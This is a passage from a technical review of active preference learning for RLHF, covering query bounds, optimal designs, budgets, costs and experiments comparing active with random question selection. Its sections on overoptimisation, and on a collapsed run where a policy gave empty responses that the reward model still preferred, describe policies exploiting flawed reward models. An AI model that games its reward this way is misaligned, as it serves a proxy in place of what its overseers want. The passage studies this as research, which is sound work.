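| Medium programming problems | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | **18.8** |
| Hard programming problems | 8.7 | 9.4 | 9.2 | **9.7** |

Most of the differences between DEPO and the earlier bonuses are small, and the win rate depends on setting the bonus to the right strength. On the first test, doubling the bonus lowered the win rate from 74.1% to 72.4%, and cutting the bonus to a tenth lowered the win rate to 72.2%, slightly below DPO without a bonus.

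It is also unclear how much the coverage measure contributes. With the default settings, DEPO scales $b$ to a typical value of about 0.02. This changes the push for a typical pair by at most about 2%, so the method behaves much like one whose bonus ignores past comparisons. DEPO's comparisons did cover a somewhat wider range of responses than those of the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues draw both responses from the current policy, the practice that Li and Yan criticise. In Zhang and colleagues' test, this had a slightly higher win rate (92.5%) than comparing the previous policy with the starting model (91.7%). They did not test Li and Yan's proposal of comparing the current policy with the previous one.

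### Uncertainty from the last layer

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, use methods from preferential Bayesian optimisation in RLHF without an ensemble. They train one neural reward model, then treat only its last-layer parameters as uncertain, about 512 in their language model. They use a *Laplace approximation*, which centres a Gaussian on the fitted parameters, as Chu and Ghahramani did for their hidden values. The Gaussian's covariance is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, so a parameter is more uncertain if changing it hardly affects the fit.

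The system picks the first response by Thompson sampling. It picks the opponent with a weighted average of two standardised scores:

$$J=\alpha\,J_{\text{strong}}+(1-\alpha)\,J_{\text{uncertain}}.$$

The first score is higher for stronger opponents, and the second is higher for opponents for which the win probability has more variance. With $\alpha=1$ the system selects opponents by strength alone, and with $\alpha=0$ by uncertainty alone.

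Cercola and colleagues first compared this hybrid with preferential Bayesian optimisation on a standard test function with a narrow, curved valley. With two settings, the hybrid's final error was 44% lower on average. With ten settings, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 queries, while the hybrid completed all 4,000. With 50 settings, only the hybrid could run, and it was still improving when the ten-hour limit ended the test.

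They then trained a small language model with 70 million parameters, again with a reward model as the rater. After 1,400 comparisons, the hybrid's reward model predicted 59.7% of new choices correctly with $\alpha=0.5$, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. Every other value of $\alpha$ also did better than random selection, but the values differed too little to show which was best.

With 3,500 comparisons, the hybrid reached 63.5% accuracy with $\alpha=1$, and random selection reached 54.9%. The researchers suggest that uncertain opponents matter less once the reward model has enough data. But they base this on one run per setting, and random selection did slightly worse with 3,500 comparisons than with 1,400. Guessing would give 50%, so neither reward model was very accurate, and the researchers did not test whether the better one led to a better policy.

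## How many questions are needed: bounds, optimal designs and schedules

A *query bound* is a theorem about how many answers are needed across a whole class of tasks, whereas an experiment measures how many one method needed on one task. It typically states that after $n$ answers, the system's choice is within $\epsilon$ of the best with probability at least $1-\delta$, provided the rewards and the raters meet certain conditions. An upper bound guarantees that $n$ answers are enough for a particular method, and a lower bound proves that no method can succeed with fewer. Most bounds give only a rate of growth, without constants and logarithms, so they are more useful for showing why a problem needs many answers than for setting a budget.

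### What one comparison adds

Suppose a response's hidden value is a weighted sum of its features, $r=w^\top\phi$, and raters follow Bradley–Terry. Let $x=\phi(A)-\phi(B)$ be the difference in features and $p$ the chance that the rater picks A. The comparison then adds

$$p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}$$

to the *Fisher information matrix*, which measures how precisely the answers determine the weights. With many answers, the inverse of this matrix approximates the covariance of the estimated weights.

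The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even match and 0.01 when A wins 99% of the time. *Reviving The Classics* compares a lopsided question to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. The factor $xx^\top$ grows with the square of the difference in features. Two identical responses are evenly matched, but their $x$ is zero, so the answer adds no information.

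For example, suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and the system estimates that each has a weight of 1. The information matrix from earlier answers has 4 for accuracy, 1 for brevity and zeros elsewhere, so the brevity weight is less certain. Its determinant is 4. The table shows how four possible questions would change it.

| How A differs from B | Chance that the rater picks A | $p(1-p)$ | New determinant |
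|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points more accurate | 88% | 0.105 | 4.42 |
| 2 points briefer | 88% | 0.105 | 5.68 |
| 2 points better on both | 98% | 0.018 | 4.35 |
| 2 points more accurate, 2 points less brief | 50% | 0.250 | **9.00** |

The question about brevity adds more information than the one about accuracy, even though the rater's choice is equally predictable in both, because earlier answers cover brevity poorly. The question that trades brevity against accuracy adds the most, because its two responses differ a lot and the rater could still pick either.

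A *D-optimal design* is the set of questions that gives the largest determinant. With two features, the area of the region that probably contains the true weights is inversely proportional to the square root of the determinant. The trade-off question shrinks that area by a third, and the accuracy question by 5%.

The best design depends on the weights the system is trying to learn. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls this difficulty local optimality. If the true weight of accuracy is 3, the rater picks the more accurate response in the trade-off question 98% of the time, and the determinant rises only to 4.35. A system can reduce the risk of using a poor design by recalculating the design as answers come in. For deep reward models, the formula is also only an approximation around the current estimate, and Liu and colleagues note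 that nobody has fully studied how good it is.

### Bounds on regret and queries

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, prove a bound for preferential Bayesian optimisation. Apart from logarithms, the total regret of their method over $T$ comparisons grows no faster than

$$\sqrt{\Gamma_T\,T},$$

where $\Gamma_T$ is the most that $T$ answers could reveal about the function. For very smooth functions $\Gamma_T$ grows slowly, so four times as many comparisons roughly halve the average regret per comparison. An earlier bound grew as $(\Gamma_T T)^{3/4}$, which would require sixteen times as many.

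The bound for MaxMinLCB was $\kappa^2\,\Gamma_T\sqrt{T}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$ for any pair. If all options are equally good, $\kappa$ is 4. If hidden values range from −5 to 5, $\kappa$ is over 22,000 and its square is nearly 500 million. Kayal and colleagues remove this factor by working in rounds. In each round, their system asks about the most uncertain pairs, then drops every option that another almost certainly beats. The remaining options are closely matched, so the system stops asking lopsided questions.

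For very smooth functions, the number of comparisons needed to get within $\epsilon$ of the best option grows as $1/\epsilon^2$. The number of numerical ratings needed grows at the same rate, which is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that the two forms of question differ only by a constant factor.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, studied a system that receives a stream of prompts and decides for each whether to ask the rater. With $d$ features, its regret and its number of queries grow as

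$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in value between a best response and a worse one for any prompt. The number of prompts appears in neither, so the system eventually stops both asking questions and making mistakes. It asks only when its uncertainty about a pair exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Each question reduces the uncertainty in its direction, so only about $d/\tau^2$ questions can exceed the threshold. Setting $\tau$ in proportion to $\Delta/\sqrt d$ gives the query bound. With a threshold of zero, the system asks about every prompt, and regret grows as $d\sqrt T$.

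They also built a practical version for DPO, which the proof doesn't cover. It queries the rater only when the model's implied rewards for two responses are close. Otherwise it trains on the model's own prediction as if a rater had given it. With 32,000 answers from raters, it averaged 59.01 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.66 for ordinary DPO with 62,000. But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.60 after 35,700 answers, so the last 26,000 or so added almost nothing. Without training on the model's predictions, the active version scored about 58.5 with 38,000 to 43,000 answers. The improvement therefore came mainly from those predictions, not from the choice of questions.

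*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) gives a bound on the number of queries that doesn't depend on the desired accuracy. Its system explores the environment without rewards, then asks about the rewards of selected situations. The number of queries grows with the length of the task and the square of the complexity of the possible reward functions. A bound like this can't hold for arbitrary rewards on a continuous scale, because halving the error of noisy ratings takes four times as many ratings. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) treats reducing regret and reducing queries as competing goals and proves a nearly optimal balance between them.

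For online RLHF, the growth rate of a regret bound can be a poor guide to how informative the bound is. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) shows that a system without an exploration bonus can have regret that grows only with $\log T$. The penalty for drifting from the reference model keeps the policy from abandoning any response completely, so some exploration happens anyway. However, the bound for Bradley–Terry contains the factor $e^{2/\beta}/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. At a typical $\beta$ of 0.02, that factor is about $10^{45}$. Li and Yan's bound grows faster, as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or roughly $\sqrt T$ for the same $\beta$, but it has no exponential factor, so it is more informative for any realistic number of questions. A follow-up, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026), removes the greedy bound's dependence on the *eluder dimension*,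 a measure of how complex the reward functions can be.

### Small gaps

Under Bradley–Terry, if the gap $g$ between two options is small, the better one wins a comparison with probability of about $\tfrac12+\tfrac g4$. A rater needs to make about $11/g^2$ comparisons for the majority to favour the better option 95% of the time, which is about 43 comparisons for a gap of 0.5 and 1,080 for a gap of 0.1.

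Choosing the wrong option also adds less regret when the gap is small. If the system makes about $1/\Delta^2$ mistakes and each adds $\Delta$ to the regret, the total is about $1/\Delta$, so regret has one fewer power of $1/\Delta$ than the number of queries. If an option within $\epsilon$ of the best is good enough, the system can stop without resolving gaps smaller than $\epsilon$.

A reward model that has to rank every pair correctly can't ignore them. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, express the difficulty of this task as

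$$\rho^*=\min_\lambda\max_x\frac{x^\top H_\lambda^{-1}x}{(w^\top x)^2},$$

where $\lambda$ divides the questions among the pairs and $H_\lambda$ is the resulting Fisher information per question. The numerator is the model's variance about a pair, and the denominator is the squared gap. The best allocation makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. The number of answers needed by their method grows mainly with $\rho^*$. They also prove a lower bound, and $\rho^*$ is at most about 2.6 times the corresponding quantity there if no response wins more than 95% of the time.

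D-optimal designs don't account for the estimated gap between two responses. Suppose this gap is 3 ± 1.5 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The better response is already clear only in the first pair, but a D-optimal design may still choose that pair because its uncertainty is larger. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the uncertainty and chooses the pair with the highest result. Here it chooses the second pair, which scores 0.3, over the first, which scores −1.5.

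Suppose there are 20 pairs, each depending on a different feature. Nineteen have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1, so the close pair needs about 100 times as many answers as any other. If one unit is the number of answers needed for a pair with a gap of 1, a rule based only on uncertainty needs about $20\times100=2{,}000$ units, because it divides questions almost evenly among the pairs. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $19+100=119$ units, because it drops each pair once its answer is clear.

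The new rule combines the D-optimal criterion with a preference for pairs with the smallest estimated gap. On Anthropic's public comparisons of helpful and harmless responses, it predicted held-out choices better than either criterion alone. The D-optimal rule did well early and then improved little, while asking about the pairs with the smallest estimated gap did poorly at first and caught up later.

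### The assumptions and real raters

These bounds hold only under conditions that human raters and language models rarely meet. Ji and colleagues assume that the gap $\Delta$ is known in advance. They suggest trying several values, but each trial may need more answers. Zhao and Jun's method doesn't need the smallest gap in advance, but that gap must be above zero. Among thousands of prompts, some will have two responses that are almost equally good, so the smallest gap will be close to zero and the bound will be very large.

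Most of the bounds for language models also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known, fixed features. The features usually come from the language model's last layer, which has many. Mistral 7B, the base for Ji and colleagues' model, has 4,096. With $d=4{,}096$, even $\Delta=1$ makes $d^2/\Delta^2$ about 17 million, compared with the 32,000 answers their practical version used. Training the whole network also changes the features, so they are no longer fixed. Zhao and Jun froze the network and trained only the final layer, which fits the theory but isn't how developers usually train reward models.

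Constant factors can be just as large. In one of Zhao and Jun's simulations, with 100 pairs, 15 features and a 10% chance of failure, the formula for the provable method's warm-up phase requires about six million answers, but the version they ran used 75. The provable method also has to ask all its main questions a second time, because its confidence formula holds only for questions chosen without regard to the answers.

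The Bradley–Terry model makes little allowance for misclicks, so one misclick on a lopsided pair can shift the estimated weights a lot. The theory also treats repeated answers as independent. If a rater remembers an earlier choice and repeats it, further answers about the same close pair add almost no information.

Disagreement among raters is probably more damaging. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer thorough ones, a model with one hidden value per response will estimate a gap near zero between a short answer and a thorough one. A rule that concentrates on small gaps will keep selecting that pair, although more ratings can't produce a winner. Query bounds can't settle what a system should estimate in such cases. Liu and colleagues ask whether it should be the average preference, the preference of each group, or something else.

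Differences in reliability are easier to include. In the model that multiplies each rater's gap by a number $b$, the Fisher information of an answer is $b^2p(1-p)xx^\top$. For an evenly matched pair, one answer from a rater with $b=3$ gives as much information as 36 answers from a rater with $b=0.5$. Choosing the rater can therefore reduce the number of questions more than choosing the question does, if the system can estimate $b$ with few extra questions. But a person's reliability may vary by topic, for example between cooking and code.

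### Spending the budget over time

A project with a budget of 1,000 answers could collect them all before training, spread them evenly over training, or collect more when the policy is changing faster. If the policy's KL divergence grows by 4, 2, 1 and 1 in successive quarters of training, a schedule proportional to policy change would allocate 500, 250, 125 and 125 answers.

Collecting all the raters' answers at the start of training works badly. Christiano and colleagues found in 2017 that when they did this, the reward model often captured only part of the task. In the game Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to very long rallies. Asghari and colleagues also found that online training did much better than offline training with the same number of answers.

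Collecting answers over several rounds also has limits. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment with four rounds of 1,000 comparisons, overoptimisation decreased from round to round, but most methods gained little after the third, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Each round added to the total number of answers, so the experiment doesn't compare ways of dividing a fixed budget.

There is less evidence on whether to spread questions evenly or ask more of them early. Christiano and colleagues gradually reduced the rate of questions during training. Expected policy divergence also asks more questions early, roughly in proportion to how much the policy changes, but it reduces the number of questions needed through which ones it asks as well as when it asks them.

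For finding a single best option, Kayal and colleagues' theory suggests the opposite schedule, with a small first round followed by larger ones. Each later round's size is the square root of the product of the previous round's size and the total budget. With 1,000 comparisons, the rounds contain 32, 179, 424 and the remaining 365. Later rounds are larger because a few answers are enough to drop the worst options, but the close contenders left at the end need many more. This advice doesn't carry over directly to a policy that keeps producing new behaviour.

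### When too few answers do harm

A reward model trained on too little data can make a policy worse. Suppose the values of a language model's ordinary responses are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model scores these responses perfectly. One response in 1,000 is confident nonsense with a true value of −2, but the reward model gives it a score of 5 because no rater has seen anything like it. The system samples $N$ responses and returns the highest-scoring one.

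| Responses sampled | Chance of including nonsense | Average predicted score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.4 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 5.0 | −2.0 |

In overoptimisation, the predicted score keeps rising while the true value peaks and then collapses. The number of answers matters because it affects how likely a rater is to see the bad response. A hundred random comparisons have an 18% chance of including it, and a thousand have an 86% chance.

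In 2023, Gao and colleagues measured this effect with a large reward model in place of raters. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. They also varied the number of comparisons but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

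$$\text{gain}\;\propto\;\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the limit on KL divergence. The reasoning is simple. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of $m$ normally distributed values is about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above average. A policy restricted to a divergence of $K$ can gain at most $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations. The smaller of the two limits applies.

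Aouad and colleagues tested the law on reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater. They used up to 300,000 comparisons of responses to 1,000 prompts. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation and fitted better than linear or square-root growth in the number of comparisons.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only 40%, and going from 3,000 to 30,000 raises it by 13%. Because the curve is so flat, a selection rule that improves the result slightly can appear to save a huge number of answers.

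The law also implies that the limit on divergence should grow with $\log M$. Each extra unit of divergence requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons, and a policy that exceeds the limit relies on scores that the answers don't support. The exact limit depends on how well answers about one prompt apply to others, which developers would have to measure. The theory covers only pairs chosen in advance, so it doesn't show how active selection would change the curve.

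Choosing the most extreme responses from a larger pool can also make training data worse if the judgements of those responses don't improve. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on the responses that a reward model scored highest and lowest for each prompt. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400, although the training loss kept improving.

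### Counting the whole cost

Human time is only one of the costs. If a system asks $n$ questions and generates $m$ rollouts, the total is

$$C=n\,(c_{\text{answer}}+c_{\text{selection}})+m\,c_{\text{rollout}}.$$

Ji and colleagues report regret and the number of queries separately, while some other researchers subtract a penalty for each query from the reward. Combining them into a single total is useful only if someone can measure reward and queries in the same unit.

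ActiveUltraFeedback shows how much the prices matter. Its best rules needed at most a sixth as many comparisons as random selection, but they also needed 30 responses per prompt instead of two. At the rate Melikidze and colleagues estimated, those responses take about 100 GPU hours for active selection and 40 for random selection. The table assumes $2 per GPU hour and excludes the computing used for selection.

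| Price of an answer | Active, 10,000 answers | Random, 60,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| $0.70 | $7,200 | $42,080 |
| $0.10 | $1,200 | $6,080 |
| $0.001 | $210 | $140 |

Active selection is far cheaper at either price for human answers. If a language model can answer instead, random selection is cheaper at a tenth of a cent per answer, and the two methods cost the same at about a quarter of a cent.

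When the budget is small, computing which questions to ask can account for most of the cost. Lindner and colleagues' full method took about 40 hours for 20 ratings, or two hours per rating, which adds $4 to each at $2 an hour. The rater also has to wait during the computation, and a specialist who must stay available for 40 hours costs far more than one who answers 20 questions in a row. The robot hand's rater had a similar problem on a smaller scale. If each of the 150 grasps took 30 seconds, the six ratings would have taken a few minutes of a 75-minute session, but the rater would have had to be there for all of it.

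## Does active selection beat random selection?

Active selection uses extra computing and can keep a rater waiting, so each answer has to improve the system more than the answer to a random question would. Random selection is a strong competitor because it doesn't rely on an estimate of uncertainty, which could be wrong, and it produces varied questions without any special rule.

### Early mixed results

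Christiano and colleagues chose questions by ensemble disagreement in 2017. Their system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, used three reward models to predict the rater's choice for each pair, and asked about the pairs where the predictions varied most. They then repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs and changed nothing else. A simulated rater gave 700 answers per run on the robotics tasks and 5,500 on the Atari games.

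Choosing questions by disagreement helped on some tasks, made no clear difference on others, and made performance worse on a few. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation and suggested choosing questions by the expected value of the answer instead. Ibarz and colleagues dropped active selection from a follow-up system in 2018.

Asking fewer questions would have saved little money in Christiano and colleagues' Atari experiments. They estimated that training on one game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 answers took about five hours of human work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. A selection rule that halved the number of questions would have saved about $18.

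*B-Pref*, the 2021 benchmark, tested learning methods with six kinds of simulated rater:

- one who always prefers the clip with the higher true reward
- one who follows Bradley–Terry and so makes more mistakes on close pairs
- one who picks the wrong clip 10% of the time
- one who skips a pair if neither clip shows good behaviour
- one who calls similar clips equal
- one who gives more weight to the end of a clip

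The learning methods often did badly with the two raters who picked wrong clips at random. Skipped pairs and ties did much less harm, and they even helped on a walking task with a four-legged robot.

*B-Pref* compared selection rules on this walking task, with ten runs per rule. The two uncertainty rules, ensemble disagreement and the entropy of a single model's prediction, both did better than random selection. Rules that only spread the questions over varied behaviour did no better than random and took longer to compute. When the rater could call clips equal, the uncertainty rules produced more ties than the other rules but still led to better walking. *B-Pref* also found no big gain over an even schedule from asking more of the questions early or late in training.

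### Clarke's seven hypotheses

In his Oxford master's dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, Clarke (2019) tried to find out why the 2017 results were mixed. He listed seven possible causes and tested them with a simulated rater on two small problems, in which the policy had to balance a pole on a moving cart (CartPole) or reach a goal on a grid of 16 squares.

| Possible cause | Test | Result |
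|---|---|---|
| The reward model is never retrained from scratch | Retrain it after every round | Active and random selection both improved |
| Batches are too large | Choose one question at a time instead of ten | Active selection improved |
| The acquisition function is wrong | Try four functions | None beat random selection on CartPole |
| The method of estimating uncertainty is wrong | Replace the ensemble with random changes to a single network | Still no better than random selection |
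| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Add 50 copies of one pair to the 50 candidates | Random selection did much worse, active selection did not |
| The task is too easy | Use a grid with a fixed goal and no hazards | Active selection did not beat random selection |
| Informative behaviour is too rare | Add a square of lava near the goal | Active selection needed fewer answers |

Part of the problem was that Christiano and colleagues had used large batches, of up to 500. But on CartPole, even the improved version of active selection only matched random selection. Clarke attributes this to the task needing only about 30 answers, while earlier work on images suggested that uncertainty estimates are unreliable before about 50.

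The test with duplicate pairs supports this. Adding copies should have lowered the average information the system expected from a question, because most of the copies were redundant, but the average rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The system's estimates were good enough to keep it from repeating a question, but not good enough to rank different questions.

Active selection did better on the grid with lava, where about 95% of the clips from an untrained policy had no reward, 4% had a negative reward and 1% had a positive one. Suppose the system asks five questions in a round. Five random pairs have a 10% chance of including a clip with a positive reward. If the system first draws 50 candidate pairs, it has a 63% chance of finding such a clip among them, and a good acquisition function will then select it. If only one clip in 10,000 had a positive reward, the 50 candidates would include one 1% of the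 time, and an acquisition function can't select a clip that isn't among the candidates.

Clarke concludes that the benefit of active selection depends on how many answers a good reward model needs and how often the policy produces informative behaviour. Active selection should beat random selection when the reward is hard to learn and informative behaviour is uncommon but not too rare to appear among the candidates. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three runs on the grid with lava and one on the easier grid.

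### "Random Is Hard to Beat"

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, made a similar comparison with language models. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters by online DPO. Each round of active selection had four steps:

1. The policy writes several responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The system keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, estimated as $-\frac1M\sum_{m}\log\pi(y^{(m)}\mid x)$ from the $M$ responses to each prompt.
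3. Among those prompts, it selects the pairs of responses with the largest gap in DPO's implied reward.
4. A judge picks the better response in each pair, and DPO updates the policy.

Random selection replaced steps 2 and 3 with a random draw and used the same number of answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness and helpfulness and from UltraFeedback. The judges were a weak reward model (DeBERTa), a strong one (Skywork), one trained for safety (Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5.

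The researchers measured how often the judge preferred the trained model's response to the starting model's. They also measured the change in average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks to check whether training had damaged the model's general ability. The table averages results over three models, with three runs each. The last row instead averages over the three GPT-5 judges for one seven-billion-parameter model.

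| Prompts | Judge | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Beaver | 67.1% | **74.6%** | −3.6 | −0.3 |
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa | 83.5% | **96.9%** | −9.7 | −1.1 |
| Harmlessness | Skywork | **70.5%** | 69.0% | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | **79.7%** | 70.0% | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa | **92.7%** | 86.9% | +1.4 | +1.7 |
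| Helpfulness | Skywork | **75.0%** | 68.3% | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| UltraFeedback | DeBERTa | **77.4%** | 56.4% | +1.1 | −2.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Skywork | 47.2% | **57.0%** | −9.8 | −6.5 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 versions | **55.4%** | 49.9% | +0.1 | 0.0 |

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 combinations of prompts, judge and model, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. Many of the differences are within the variation between runs, but some are large. When GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness, one model reached an 85% win rate with random selection and 66% with active selection.

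Active selection also took about 20 times as long. One cycle of choosing questions and updating the policy took 181 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. If each cycle collects 64 answers, active selection adds 2.7 seconds of computing per answer, which costs about 0.15 cents at $2 per GPU hour. A human answer costs far more than that, so active selection could easily pay for itself with human raters if it reduced the number of answers needed, but it did not do so in these experiments.

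### Runs that collapsed

Active selection did better in one respect, keeping the smaller Gemma model's accuracy on the harmlessness prompts almost unchanged. With random selection, that accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may reduce variation between runs when training is fragile.

The losses came from a few very bad runs. With Beaver, the average of −9.6 and standard deviation of 15.9 are consistent with one run that lost about 28 points and two that hardly changed. In one such collapse, the average response shrank from 206 characters to none over 500 training steps. The trained model gave empty responses to all 16 sampled prompts, yet Beaver preferred its responses more than 70% of the time.

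In the table, active selection has the higher win rate only in the three rows where random selection lost several points of accuracy on average. Avoiding collapse may therefore explain most of its wins. But active selection did not reliably prevent collapse. On UltraFeedback with Skywork as the judge, two of the three models lost more than nine points on average under both rules. With DeBERTa, one model lost nine points under active selection and none under random selection. Three runs are too few to estimate how often a rare failure happens.

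The researchers point out that they tested only one active method, on two sources of prompts, with models of up to seven billion parameters. They suggest that modern language models already contain most of the knowledge they need, and that responses from the current policy are informative enough without selection. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't test it against other explanations.

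### The baseline and online training

These results are compatible with the tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues reported in 2026, because Asghari and colleagues compared against offline RLHF. Oh and colleagues' random selection already benefited from online training, since it used responses from the current policy.

Comparing Asghari and colleagues' two online variants is fairer, and the active one did better. It also had a larger head, but larger heads didn't improve the other variants, so most of the difference probably came from the choice of questions. Active selection can therefore add to the benefit of online training, but by less than the tenfold figure suggests.

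Melikidze and colleagues compared active selection rules with random selection from the same responses. In one experiment with DPO, their two new rules beat random selection, but three older uncertainty-based rules did worse than random.

### What the uncertainty estimate measures

Oh and colleagues' method scores prompts by entropy, which is high when the language model could answer in many ways. This is true of any request for a poem, so entropy doesn't directly measure uncertainty about what the rater wants. The formula also adds up the surprise of every token (a word or part of a word), so it favours prompts with long responses. A 200-token response with an average surprise of 0.5 per token scores 100, while a 10-token response with an average of 2 scores 20.

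The second part of the method selects the pairs with the largest implied reward gaps. As with APLP, these pairs become less useful once the policy's predictions are accurate. *CoAct* (2026) describes a baseline from the same 2024 paper by Muldrew and colleagues that instead selects the pairs with the lowest certainty. Two tests of "active preference learning" can therefore use opposite selection rules.

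A better estimate of model uncertainty doesn't guarantee a better policy. Melikidze and colleagues' InfoMax rule used an ensemble to estimate uncertainty and still did worse than random selection when the policy was trained with DPO.

### How varied the candidates are

Active selection can't help much if all the available questions are about equally informative. Suppose the information from a candidate question is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the system's estimate of it has a correlation of $\rho$ with the true value. If the system picks the highest estimate among ten candidates, the expected information is

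$$m+1.54\,\rho\,s,$$

because the highest of ten normally distributed values is 1.54 standard deviations above average. The table assumes that a random question gives 0.30 bits.

| Standard deviation among candidates | Correlation of estimate with truth | Information from the selected question | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 bits | 1.0 | 0.33 bits | 10% |
| 0.15 bits | 1.0 | 0.53 bits | 77% |
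| 0.15 bits | 0.3 | 0.37 bits | 23% |
| 0.15 bits | −0.3 | 0.23 bits | −23% |

Active selection gains little over random selection when the candidate questions are about equally informative, even if it estimates their informativeness perfectly. A mediocre estimate can help more if the questions differ in how informative they are. If the estimate favours the less informative questions, active selection does worse than random selection.

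*RENEW* (2026) uses comparisons to train a world model, which predicts what will happen after each action. Active selection helped in fine-tuning an existing model but had little advantage over random selection in training one from scratch. The paper suggests that the existing model was most uncertain where its earlier data was sparse, which gave the questions clear targets, whereas a new model is about equally uncertain everywhere.

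The pool of candidates may also explain part of the conflict between the language-model results. Melikidze and colleagues' best rules relied on a pool of models of very different quality, while Oh and colleagues drew all their responses from one policy. But Asghari and colleagues also used one policy, and their active variant still beat random selection, so responses from a single policy can vary enough for selection to help.

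In robotics, changing the pool of possible questions can help more than choosing carefully from it. *LEMUR* (2026) selected the most uncertain pairs of clips from a pool ten times as large as it needed, and performance improved only modestly over random selection. How much behaviour each question covered mattered much more. Hu and colleagues similarly found, in their work on query-policy alignment, that random questions about recent behaviour could do better than uncertainty-based questions drawn from a longer history.

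Random selection does worst when the goal is to find a single best option. Ou and colleagues tested the optimisers behind their interfaces on four test functions with 5 to 20 settings, and every optimiser beat random exploration. If a good result requires every setting to be within a particular tenth of its range, a random trial succeeds once in 100,000 attempts with five settings, and almost never with 20. Training a reward model doesn't depend on finding one exact question, because many different questions can provide the same information.

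### The size of the budget

Active selection tends to help most with a medium-sized budget. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) tested ensemble disagreement on a simulated running robot after 25, 50 or 100 initial questions. It beat random selection each time, with the largest gain after 50 questions. The researchers think 25 answers are too few to train an ensemble that can judge its own uncertainty, while 100 are enough for a good reward model without active selection.

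The same numbers won't apply to other tasks, because whether a budget is small or large depends on what the system has to learn. A thousand answers may be plenty for a reward with five features but too few for a language model.

Because learning curves flatten, a large saving in answers can go with a tiny improvement in performance, so a comparison should report both.

### Who answers

Most of these tests used simulated raters, partly because, as Lin and colleagues note, new responses have no recorded human judgements. Simulated raters also make it practical to repeat an experiment many times, but the questions that are hard for them may differ from those that are hard for people.

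In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), human preferences sometimes differed from the programmed reward. Five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true score under that reward shown above it to help with close pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them still preferred the clip with the lower score. A movement can score well and still look clumsy to a person.

How easily people can compare the chosen pairs could help or hurt active selection. Ensemble disagreement can pick pairs that people can't tell apart, while information gain tends to pick pairs that people find easier. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf experiment, information gain beat random selection. This is some of the clearest evidence for active selection with real raters, but the experiment used a small task and a Gaussian process.

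Christiano and colleagues trained policies with human answers, but they compared random and active selection only with simulated answers. Human answers were half to fully as useful as simulated ones on all but one of the robotics tasks. On that task they were more useful, because the raters had instructions to favour a robot that stood upright. Each of these human results came from a single run.

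### What a fair test requires

A fair test of active selection changes only the choice of questions. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* replaces its selection rule with random selection and keeps the rest of the system fixed. It also applies its selection rule to the competing methods, to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of the type of feedback.

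Active and random selection should be compared using the same number of answers, counting skipped questions and any answers collected before active selection starts. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared the two this way for a reward model that scores each step of a solution. It trained one version on 256,000 examples kept by active selection and another on 256,000 drawn at random from a pool of over a million, with the same annotator for both. The actively selected examples gave significantly better results on a public benchmark. However, both versions started from a model that active selection had already helped to train.

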